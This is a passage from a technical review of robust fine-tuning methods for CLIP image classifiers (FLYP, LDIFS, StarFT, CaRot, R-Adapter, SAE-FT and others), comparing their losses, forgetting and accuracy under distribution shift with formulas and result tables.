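Mukhoti and colleagues also tracked how far each method moved the encoder's internal vectors. The methods that forgot more also moved the vectors farther, both on the training task and on other datasets. L2-SP moved them at first and then brought them partly back. This led to LDIFS, a penalty on the movement itself:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Phi_1(x_i) - \Phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2
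$$

Here Φ₀(*x*) joins the vectors that the original encoder produces for picture *x* at five points in the network, each scaled to length one. Φ₁(*x*) is the same for the fine-tuned encoder, and λ is usually 10. The penalty uses only pictures from the fine-tuning task, but it also keeps the vectors for pictures from other datasets close to their original positions. Penalising changes in the last layer's vectors alone worked much less well.

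With a linear probe as the starting head, LDIFS gave a positive average change on eight of the ten tasks and +0.9 points overall. Its accuracy on the training task was competitive with the other methods. L2-SP also protected against forgetting but lost more accuracy there (95.0% on GTSRB, against 99.3% for FLYP). LDIFS trains with cross-entropy, so preserving CLIP's other abilities did not require the pretraining loss.

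Weight interpolation also reverses much of the forgetting. The next table shows the change in probe accuracy on five other datasets before and after averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights, with the mixing coefficient tuned on the fine-tuning task.

| Fine-tuned on | FLYP | FLYP, interpolated | FT | FT, interpolated | LP-FT | LP-FT, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
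| CIFAR-10 | −5.1 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | −6.5 | −1.3 | −5.6 | −1.2 | −4.1 | −0.8 |
| SVHN | −10.8 | −6.2 | −11.0 | −7.2 | −9.2 | −4.1 |

Interpolation removes nearly all of FLYP's extra forgetting relative to FT. On SVHN, where CLIP's original features are poor (a probe reaches only 65.5%), every method still loses at least 4 points.

Forgetting also matters when someone updates a model repeatedly. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on three sequences of three tasks, such as SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45, and measured performance on six datasets outside each sequence. On those datasets, FLYP lost 5.2 to 6.7 points, FT 4.7 to 5.1 and LP-FT 4.0 to 4.5. Retraining with cross-entropy at each step on all the tasks so far still lost 4.7 to 5.0 points, so rehearsing earlier fine-tuning tasks apparently didn't preserve knowledge from pretraining. With LDIFS and a probed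 head, the change was between −0.2 and +0.2 points.

### Recognising new classes by name

A linear probe needs labelled pictures from each new dataset. CLIP's usual advantage is that it needs only class names, and a FLYP model keeps a text encoder that can encode them. Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, then classifying four other datasets using class-name prompts with no further training. Morelli and colleagues later added scores for WiSE-FT (fine-tuning with weight interpolation).

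| Test set | Zero-shot | FT | FLYP | WiSE-FT | StarFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| Caltech101 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| STL-10 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| **Mean** | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.3 |

FLYP beats FT on all four datasets, by 1.9 points on average, so the contrastive recipe seems to keep more of CLIP's ability here. FLYP still scores 1.7 points below the original model, with most of the drop on CIFAR-100. Interpolating the FT model recovers more than switching to FLYP, although a fair comparison would interpolate FLYP as well.

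Like ImageNet, these four datasets contain everyday objects and animals, which is why Mukhoti and colleagues excluded both CIFAR sets from their ImageNet test. A model can improve on them simply because training on ImageNet made it better at recognising dogs and trucks. Scores on them therefore reflect general recognition of common objects more than how well the model retains unrelated knowledge.

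### How the two measures can disagree

Suppose all vectors lie in a plane, with heron pictures and the heron class-name prompt at 0° and crane pictures and the crane prompt at 40°. Fine-tuning then turns every image vector by 30°. Heron pictures now point at 30° and crane pictures at 70°. Both are closer to the crane prompt, so the model classifies every picture as a crane. A new linear probe places its boundary at 50° and classifies all the pictures correctly. If fine-tuning had also turned the text vectors by 30°, the prompts would still classify the pictures correctly.

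Conversely, fine-tuning can lower probe accuracy while leaving class-name accuracy unchanged. A probe can use any direction in the image vectors, including fine detail that the class-name prompts barely capture, so it loses accuracy when fine-tuning erases that detail.

Mukhoti and colleagues report both measures for the same runs. The averages below, calculated from their results for each dataset, show the change on the other eight datasets after fine-tuning on traffic signs or handwritten digits.

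| Method | GTSRB, new head | GTSRB, class names | MNIST, new head | MNIST, class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | −8.5 | −32.7 | −8.6 | −32.1 |
| FLYP-CE | −3.8 | −16.4 | −7.5 | −24.9 |
| FT | −5.9 | −23.9 | −8.8 | −28.8 |
| LP-FT | −0.9 | −11.6 | −6.0 | −35.1 |

Class-name accuracy falls several times as much as probe accuracy. Much of the information is still in the image vectors, but classifying with class names no longer recovers it. The two measures can also rank the methods differently. After fine-tuning on MNIST, LP-FT loses the least probe accuracy and the most class-name accuracy. Its trained head is not a set of text vectors, so nothing in its training keeps the image vectors aligned with the text vectors.

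### Which text encoder supplied the class names

After FLYP, these tests can use either the original text encoder or the fine-tuned one, and the choice could change the results a great deal. The fine-tuned encoder is part of the model that someone would use. Pairing the original text encoder with the fine-tuned image encoder tests a mismatched combination, like the rotated pictures with unrotated prompts.

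Mukhoti and colleagues do not specify which text encoder they used for classification, but judging by their results on the training tasks, they probably used the original throughout. With FLYP's own text encoder, they would have been testing the classifier that FLYP trained, which should do at least as well as FT on Cars. Goyal and colleagues' FLYP model scored 89.6% on Cars, about 25 points above the zero-shot ViT-B/16. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, FLYP raised class-name accuracy on Cars by only 9.2 points, compared with 18.2 for FT. On DTD, the gains were 21.4 for FLYP and 31.9 for FT. If they did use the original encoder, FLYP's fall of 32.7 points after GTSRB exaggerates what its users would lose, and the drop in probe accuracy is better evidence of forgetting.

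Kim and colleagues also don't say which text encoder they used. Their FT model has only the original one, while FLYP also has a fine-tuned one. They argue for FLYP on the grounds that it can still process language, which suggests that they used its fine-tuned text encoder. Morelli and colleagues describe the test as classification with the original CLIP text classifier and call this the standard procedure, but they copied FLYP's scores from Kim and colleagues, so their description doesn't show which encoder produced those scores.

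FLYP's 85.0% could therefore be the accuracy of the complete fine-tuned model or of its image encoder alone. Testing the saved model with each text encoder would show which, without any training.

### Birds on the wrong background

Average accuracy can hide some of a model's failures. Waterbirds is a test set of pictures that each show a landbird or a waterbird on a land or water background. Its designers deliberately placed most birds on the background that matches their type. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and a model that judges by the background gets them wrong.

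Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on Waterbirds by using the class names to classify pictures, without training on any Waterbirds pictures. They ran the same test on PACS, whose groups are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and on CIFAR-10.02, whose groups are CIFAR-style pictures from two sources. The worst-group score is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

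| Test set and score | Zero-shot | FT | FLYP | StarFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 25.9 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 40.2 |
| Waterbirds, average | 87.1 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| PACS, worst group | 87.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| PACS, average | 93.0 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02, worst group | 47.0 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10.02, average | 87.0 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 90.2 |

After FLYP, average accuracy on Waterbirds was almost unchanged, but worst-group accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Kim and colleagues found lower accuracy than CLIP's in both minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. This fits a model that gives more weight to the background, because a simple bias towards answering "landbird" would lower accuracy on the first group but raise it on the second.

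Suppose the bird adds 2 points to the correct label's score and the background adds 1 point to the score of the label it usually appears with. The model then labels a waterbird on land correctly, by 2 points to 1. If fine-tuning raises the background's contribution to 3 points, the model labels the same picture a landbird, while its margin on a waterbird on water grows from 3 points to 5. Gains in the large groups can then cancel out losses in the small ones.

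The evidence is limited in other ways. FT's worst-group score rose slightly on Waterbirds, so fine-tuning on ImageNet does not always increase reliance on backgrounds. FLYP also raised the worst-group score on CIFAR-10.02 by 14 points. Kim and colleagues add heat maps in which FLYP attends to the snow around a husky and the sand around a rattlesnake, but they show only a few selected images. The zero-shot model already scored very poorly on its worst Waterbirds group, so FLYP worsened a reliance on backgrounds that came from pretraining.

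### StarFT's remedy

StarFT keeps FLYP's loss and adds a penalty against learning such cues. It works as follows:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-3.5) for features that often mislead image classifiers. It lists background, texture and resolution.
2. Ask for keywords for each feature and turn them into phrases that can follow a class name, such as "in the snow" or "on the beach". The main experiments use only the background phrases.
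3. For each training picture, make the usual FLYP caption and a second caption with a random phrase, for example "a photo of a heron in the snow".
4. Compute the contrastive loss on the usual captions.
5. Score the pictures against the second captions with both the model in training and a frozen copy of zero-shot CLIP. Leave out the captions of the picture's own class and convert the remaining scores to probabilities.
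6. Penalise the difference between the two sets of probabilities, then update both encoders.

With *q*ᵢ as the probabilities from the model in training and *q̃*ᵢ as those from zero-shot CLIP, the full loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FLYP}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\tilde q_i \,\Vert\, q_i\right)
$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*_KL is zero when the two distributions are equal. The weight λ starts at 0.5 for ImageNet and decreases linearly during training. If a heron stands in snow and the model begins to favour "a photo of a crane in the snow" more than zero-shot CLIP does, the penalty rises. Step 5 leaves out the correct class because zero-shot CLIP can be badly wrong about it on difficult tasks, and copying its confidence would interfere with learning.

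On Waterbirds, StarFT raised worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points and average accuracy by 3.0 points over zero-shot CLIP, and by 18.7 and 2.9 points over FLYP. But its worst-group accuracy was still 40.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. On PACS, StarFT raised both scores by only 1.7 points over zero-shot CLIP.

The penalty keeps the model's predictions close to zero-shot CLIP's, so by itself it can only stop a bias from growing. It does not directly explain why StarFT beats zero-shot CLIP on the minority groups. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, may improve the model's recognition of birds while the penalty keeps its reliance on the background steady. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

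They also did not test whether the phrases about backgrounds are necessary on Waterbirds. On the shifted ImageNet sets, matching zero-shot CLIP on plain captions added 2.6 points over FLYP, adding random words to the captions added another 0.6, and replacing the random words with misleading phrases added only 0.4 more. Most of the gain there came from staying close to the original model, as with LDIFS, rather than from naming the cues to avoid.

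### Misleading cues and goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for a system that learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal during training, and keeps pursuing it when the two no longer coincide. The Waterbirds result is similar, since a model can identify birds by their background until a waterbird appears on land. It shows that a model can come to rely more on such a cue even when trained with the pretraining loss, and that average accuracy can hide the change. However, these models assign labels and do not plan or act towards an outcome, so the result is evidence about cues, not goals. The parallel is still useful for judging remedies that keep a model close to an earlier version. Zero-shot CLIP misclassified about three quarters of its worst Waterbirds group before any fine-tuning, and a penalty for departing from such a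 reference model does not identify which of its behaviours should be dropped.

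## Comparisons with later fine-tuning methods

Most of the methods that researchers have since compared with FLYP keep the model close to the original CLIP during training. Some, such as StarFT, add this constraint to FLYP's contrastive loss, and others, such as LDIFS, add it to cross-entropy. Their results therefore show how much the contrastive loss contributes once a model is constrained.

### CaRot's error bound and penalties

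CaRot, the method from Oh and colleagues, keeps FLYP's loss and adds an orthogonality penalty and self-distillation. The two additions come from an error bound for shifted data. The bound concerns a classifier *h* that takes *d* features and outputs the probability of one of two classes. Write ε(*h*) for the mean squared difference between the classifier's output and that of an ideally calibrated one. With high probability,

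$$
\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}})} + \Delta + r(N)
$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error on the training data. The matrix Σ̃ contains the correlations between features on in-distribution data, and σ_min is its smallest singular value. Δ is the lowest combined ID and OOD error that any classifier of the same family can reach, and *r*(*N*) shrinks as the number of training examples *N* grows. The right-hand side also bounds the OOD classification error plus a term for how sharp the predictions are.

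The smallest singular value, σ_min, is small when some features nearly duplicate others. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 give σ_min = 0.1, so the second term is 2/0.1 = 20. If the two features are uncorrelated, σ_min is 1 and the term falls to 2. The bound is therefore smaller for a model with more varied features.

However, the bound is too loose to constrain the error, which can't exceed 1. The singular values of a correlation matrix average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and the second term is at least *d*. For ViT-B/16, whose image vectors have 512 numbers, the right-hand side is therefore at least 512. The proof also assumes that each feature has the same distribution on ID and OOD data, which is unlikely when the shift is from photographs to sketches.

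The bound can still suggest which quantities to reduce. Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data and found that the two ID quantities correlated strongly with the OOD errors. Adding a penalty for each ID quantity cut the squared error under shift from 0.258 to 0.188. The smallest singular values they list for these networks range from 2.1 to 6.6, which is impossible for a correlation matrix, so they presumably scaled the features differently in the experiment.

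The full CaRot loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FLYP}} + \lambda_{\text{OC}}\,\lVert V^{\top}V - I\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{SD}}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q_i^{\,I}\Vert q_i^{\,I}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q_i^{\,T}\Vert q_i^{\,T})\Big]
$$

where *N* is now the batch size. *V* is the last matrix of the image encoder, and its penalty is zero when its columns are perpendicular and have length one. The probabilities *q*ᵢ come from the model in training, which matches picture *i* to the texts in the batch and text *i* to the pictures. The probabilities *q̃*ᵢ come from a teacher, a second copy of CLIP whose weights ψ follow those of the model slowly, by ψ ← αψ + (1 − α)θ after each step. The teacher starts as the zero-shot model, so it holds back early changes the most.

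In CaRot's ablation, self-distillation contributed most of the gain under shift. With self-distillation, varying λ_OC between 0 and 1 changed mean accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets by less than 0.3 points. CaRot's expected calibration error under shift is 0.079, still slightly above the zero-shot model's 0.074.

### R-Adapter's several correct texts and margin

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, introduced R-Adapter, which changes both the loss and which weights are trained. (A different Kim and colleagues wrote the StarFT paper.) R-Adapter freezes all of CLIP's weights and inserts small trainable matrices into every layer of both encoders. If *X* is the output of a frozen block, the adapter returns *X* + *XA*, where *A* is the trainable matrix. For ViT-B/16, R-Adapter trains 20.5 million weights, compared with 149.6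 million in FLYP.

After training, one can merge each adapter into the frozen layer before it. Multiplying *A* by α first gives the layer weights

$$
W_\alpha = W_0\,(I + \alpha A) = (1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,W_0(I + A)
$$

This interpolates between the weights of the original layer *W*₀ and the fine-tuned layer *W*₀(*I* + *A*) without storing two models. The classification experiments use α = 0.5.

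The loss addresses class collisions. R-Adapter splits each picture's label equally among all texts of the right class and adds a margin δ to the cosine similarity of every wrong pair. The image-to-text half is

$$
-\sum_{i,j}\tilde y_{ij}\,\log\frac{\exp\big((s_{ij}+\delta_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((s_{ik}+\delta_{ik})/\tau\big)}
$$

where *ỹ*ᵢⱼ is 1/*n* for each of the *n* texts of the correct class, apart from a label smoothing of 5% that goes to the wrong texts. The margin δᵢⱼ is 0 for pairs of the same class and 0.05 for the rest. With τ fixed at 0.01, the margin multiplies the weight of every wrong text by *e*⁵, or about 148. The text-to-image half has the same form.

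Without the margin and the smoothing, the split-label loss equals FLYP's loss averaged over every way of reassigning the batch's prompts among pictures of the same class. FLYP draws its prompts at random, so these assignments are equally likely, and the two losses have the same average gradient at a given temperature. With one template per class, the two losses are identical. Any gain over FLYP must therefore come from the margin, the smoothing or the smaller random variation in the gradient.

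In the ablation on ViT-B/32, switching from FLYP's loss to the new one added 0.9 points on ImageNet and 0.2 under shift, before label smoothing. In the complete method, setting the margin to zero lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.3 under shift. Keeping the margin but going back to one correct text per picture lowered accuracy under shift from 54.3% to 47.0%. The margin then also applies to duplicates of the correct text, which makes class collisions much more harmful.

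These results also complicate the explanation of why masking lowered FLYP's accuracy on PatchCamelyon. Masking creates a margin of log 128, or 4.85, in a two-class batch of 256 images. R-Adapter's margin of 5 is about the same size but raised accuracy on ImageNet, so a large margin is not always harmful. It may hurt accuracy more on tumour images if their labels are less certain, but neither study tested this.

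R-Adapter's robustness comes mainly from weight interpolation. Scaling the adapters by α = 0.5 raised accuracy under shift by 5.8 points on its own. On ViT-B/16, the full method reached 82.0% on ImageNet and averaged 66.0% on the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet, compared with 81.7% and 64.4% for a cross-entropy model interpolated with the same α. About four fifths of the difference under shift comes from ImageNet-A, where R-Adapter scored 57.5% and the interpolated cross-entropy model 52.2%.

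### Cross-entropy with a tie to the original model

The methods that use cross-entropy train the image encoder and a head, as in FT, and use the original CLIP to restrict how the image vectors change. They differ in which changes they penalise. Here *f*₀(*x*) is the original encoder's vector for image *x*, *f*(*x*) is the current encoder's vector, and Δ is the difference between them.

*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CAR-FT, a method that protects information about context, such as whether a picture is a photograph or a cartoon. In a test of classifying pictures as photographs, art paintings, cartoons or sketches, zero-shot CLIP was 82.5% accurate. After fine-tuning on object labels, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, barely better than guessing among the four options.

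CAR-FT builds one text vector for each prompt template, such as "a sketch of a", by averaging that template's vectors over all classes. A softmax over a picture's scores for these vectors gives a probability for each context. The method adds the change in these probabilities to the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0^{\text{ctx}}(x)\,\Vert\,p^{\text{ctx}}(x)\big)
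$$

If zero-shot CLIP assigns a probability of 0.9 to the context "a sketch of a" for a drawing of a heron, and fine-tuning lowers this to 0.3, the penalty rises even if the model still classifies the drawing as a heron. A change in the image vector that leaves all the context probabilities the same adds no penalty.

Mao and colleagues report that CAR-FT reaches 83.3% on ImageNet and a mean of 63.0% on the four shifted sets, 9.0 points above their FT baseline under shift. In the StarFT paper, Kim and colleagues report 81.9% and 62.5% for CAR-FT, only 3.4 points above their FT baseline under shift. CAR-FT's score under shift is almost the same in both papers, but the baselines differ by about 5 points. Mao and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵ and Kim and colleagues with 10⁻⁵, which may explain much of the gap between the baselines. The same instability in the FT baseline affects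 FLYP's reported gains.

Lipsum-FT, from Nam and colleagues, replaces the templates with random strings of text. It is the training version of their energy gap. At each step the method draws *M* random strings, encodes them with the frozen text encoder as *g*₁, …, *g*_M, and penalises the change in the picture's scores for them:

$$
\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(g_m^{\top}f(x) - g_m^{\top}f_0(x)\big)^2 = \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m g_m^{\top}\Big)\Delta
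$$

The right-hand side is a squared distance between the old and new image vectors in which a direction counts more if the random text vectors tend to point along it. Changes perpendicular to every text vector add nothing to this distance. Oh and colleagues list Lipsum-FT at 83.3% on ImageNet and 62.7% on the four shifted sets.

Without the text, the penalty weights every direction equally and becomes λ‖Δ‖². Morelli and colleagues tested this as a baseline. It resembles LDIFS but applies only to the final image vector. It protects less well against forgetting, but it matched nearly all the more elaborate methods on the shifted ImageNet sets.

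### SAE-FT and the penalty on new features

Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder to decide which changes to allow. They first train the autoencoder on the original model's image vectors. Its encoder computes 2,048 feature activations for each picture and keeps the 16 largest, giving a list *s* that is almost all zeros. Its decoder, a matrix *D*, turns the list back into an image vector. The autoencoder then stays fixed while cross-entropy trains the image encoder and the head with an added penalty:

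$$
\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta - D(s - s^0)\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\frac{1}{2048}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|
$$

Here *s*⁰ is the feature list for the original vector. The first term is small when the change in the image vector can be written as a change in known features. The second term penalises features that were inactive in the original model, so training favours strengthening or weakening features that were already active.

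In one example, zero-shot CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and the feature associated with schooners was the strongest. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship feature was strongest, and the schooner feature was still active but weaker. On average, 78% of an image's original features remained active after SAE-FT, compared with 67% under the squared-distance penalty and 19% after FT.

Training the autoencoder adds about 5% to the compute needed for ten epochs on ImageNet. However, the method is sensitive to the autoencoder's size. With 32 active features instead of 16, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.0% on ImageNet-R and from 52.6% to 46.3% on ImageNet-A, although Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty weights for that test.

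### The methods side by side on ImageNet

The table gives the scores that Morelli and colleagues compiled for ViT-B/16, again without ObjectNet.

| Method | Training loss | ImageNet | Mean of the four shifts | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 68.3 | 59.5 | Kim and colleagues, StarFT |
| FT | cross-entropy | 81.3 | 59.1 | same |
| FLYP | contrastive | 82.6 | 60.6 | same |
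| CAR-FT | cross-entropy with penalty | 81.9 | 62.5 | same |
| CaRot | contrastive with penalties | 83.1 | 63.7 | same |
| StarFT | contrastive with penalty | 82.9 | 64.4 | same |
| FT with weight interpolation, α = 0.5 | cross-entropy | 81.7 | 64.4 | Wortsman and colleagues |
| Squared-distance penalty | cross-entropy with penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | Morelli and colleagues |
| SAE-FT | cross-entropy with penalty | 82.9 | 64.6 | same |

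Morelli and colleagues ran only the last two methods and copied the other rows from earlier papers. The CaRot mean is slightly off. CaRot's four entries in the StarFT paper average 63.4, and Oh and colleagues' own runs give 64.0.

The last four rows are within 0.2 points of one another under shift, and SAE-FT's mean had a standard deviation of 0.1 over three runs, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. Morelli and colleagues themselves call SAE-FT's gain over simpler penalties marginal. Most reasonable restraints on the image vectors seem to reach about the same level. Penalising the sum of absolute changes gave 82.8% and 64.3%, and confining changes to 16 fixed directions gave 82.6% and 64.5%.

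The restraints also provide some of the same benefit as weight interpolation. When Kim and colleagues interpolated the models in the StarFT comparison, mean accuracy under distribution shift rose by 2.0 points for FLYP and 1.1 for CAR-FT, but by only 0.1 for StarFT and not at all for CaRot. A model that stays close to the original during training loses less accuracy under shift, so interpolation has less to recover.

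Restraining the model more strongly still trades ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. Raising SAE-FT's overall penalty weight from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised mean accuracy under distribution shift from 64.3% to 64.7%. Choosing the weight on ImageNet validation images would favour the weaker penalty. AutoFT, which Kim and colleagues also describe, searches for the training loss itself using a small validation set of shifted data, so its scores would not be comparable with those of methods that see only ID data.

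### A larger model and the WILDS shifts

The next table extends the comparison to ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and to ViT-B/16 on the two WILDS datasets.

| Method | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, four shifts | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.6 | 72.0 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| FT | 84.7 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 86.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
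| CAR-FT | 86.3 | 71.9 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| CaRot | 87.0 | 75.6 | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| StarFT | 86.4 | 76.2 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |
| Squared-distance penalty | – | – | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 86.5 | 76.0 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

On ViT-L/14, the restrained methods again beat FLYP under distribution shift, except for CAR-FT, which trails it by 0.9 points. CAR-FT protects only context information, which seems to be too little on the larger model. SAE-FT, also trained with cross-entropy, beats FLYP by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 3.2 under distribution shift, and matches StarFT.

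CaRot scores below FT on both WILDS datasets, by 6.6 points in distribution and 6.4 under shift on iWildCam, and by 16.7 and 13.4 points on FMoW. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the running-average teacher, which starts as a zero-shot model that is poor at identifying species. This explanation is incomplete, because a fixed teacher would be even worse at identifying them. The weight on the teacher's predictions probably matters more. Oh and colleagues set this weight, λ_SD, to 1.5 for ImageNet, and the StarFT paper reports following their teacher settings.

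StarFT avoids the problem partly by leaving the correct class out of its comparison with zero-shot CLIP. When Kim and colleagues put the correct class back in, StarFT's OOD score on iWildCam fell from 37.1 to 35.0.

The squared-distance penalty gives mixed results on these datasets. On FMoW it is 2.7 points ahead of FLYP under shift, even though zero-shot CLIP classifies satellite images poorly. On iWildCam it scores 34.7 under shift, below both FT and FLYP. SAE-FT scores 38.1 there, 1.5 points above FLYP, but its standard deviation is 1.6, so the lead is uncertain.

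### Whether fine-tuning has to match the pretraining loss

The later results can be combined into a rough version of the factorial experiment missing from Goyal and colleagues' ablations. The two factors are the loss and whether the model is kept close to zero-shot CLIP. Each cell gives ViT-B/16 accuracy on ImageNet and mean accuracy on the four shifted sets.

| | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss |
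|---|---|---|
| No restraint | FT, 81.3 and 59.1 | FLYP, 82.6 and 60.6 |
| Restraint towards zero-shot CLIP | Squared-distance penalty, 82.8 and 64.5 | StarFT, 82.9 and 64.4 |

Without a penalty on how far the image vectors move during fine-tuning, the contrastive loss is 1.3 points better than cross-entropy on ImageNet and 1.5 points better under distribution shift. The two losses are level on both when the penalty is added. Under shift, the penalty adds 5.4 points to cross-entropy and 3.8 to the contrastive loss, much more than the choice of loss does. Cross-entropy with the penalty therefore matches or beats contrastive fine-tuning on these shifts, so matching the pretraining loss is not necessary for robustness to them.

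The comparison is imperfect because the two restraints differ. StarFT penalises changes in caption scores and also trains the text encoder. The figures also come from two research groups, and Morelli and colleagues used batches of 32 pictures while Kim and colleagues used 512. Morelli and colleagues list no score for plain FT of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in their own setup, so some of the 5.4 points could come from the setup. Their results for SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-like model, make this less likely. Fine-tuning it without a penalty lowered the mean under shift from 71.8% to 60.5%, whereas SAE-FT raised it to 73.0%.

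CaRot's ablation suggests the opposite, because the contrastive loss still did better when both losses were combined with self-distillation. One group did all the runs, which makes the comparison cleaner in that respect. But CaRot's teacher is updated along with the model, so it restrains the model less than a fixed copy of zero-shot CLIP would. The contrastive loss may help mainly when the restraint is weak. Training with each loss under the same fixed penalty would test this.

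The inference also does not hold for iWildCam, where the squared-distance penalty performs worse than FLYP under distribution shift, probably because it limits necessary changes to the encoder.

### What FLYP's text encoder still offers

The main defense of FLYP is that it keeps a text encoder matched to the fine-tuned image encoder, so the model is not limited to a fixed list of classes. This is a strong argument for FLYP over plain fine-tuning, which moves the image vectors away from the original text vectors.

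The argument is weaker against methods that keep the image vectors close to their original positions, because the original text encoder still matches them. A model trained on ImageNet with the squared-distance penalty, using the original text encoder, averaged 87.8% in the class-name test on CIFAR-10 and three other everyday datasets, higher than both FLYP and zero-shot CLIP.

FLYP has a clearer advantage when someone wants to add a class after training. In a cross-entropy model, training has adjusted the 1,000 existing class vectors but not the new text vector, so their scores might not be on the same scale. FLYP computes the old and new class vectors with the same text encoder.

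The contrastive loss also works on tasks with no fixed set of labels for a classification head, such as cross-modal retrieval, in which a model has to find the picture that fits a caption, or the reverse. In the R-Adapter paper's experiments, training ViT-B/16 with FLYP's loss on COCO, a collection of pictures with five captions each, raised the share of captions for which the right picture ranked first from 33.1% to 51.7%. On Flickr30K, which was not used in training, the share rose from 62.1% to 76.3%. R-Adapter, which combines its own contrastive loss with adapters and interpolation, reached 53.5% on COCO and 78.4% on Flickr30K.
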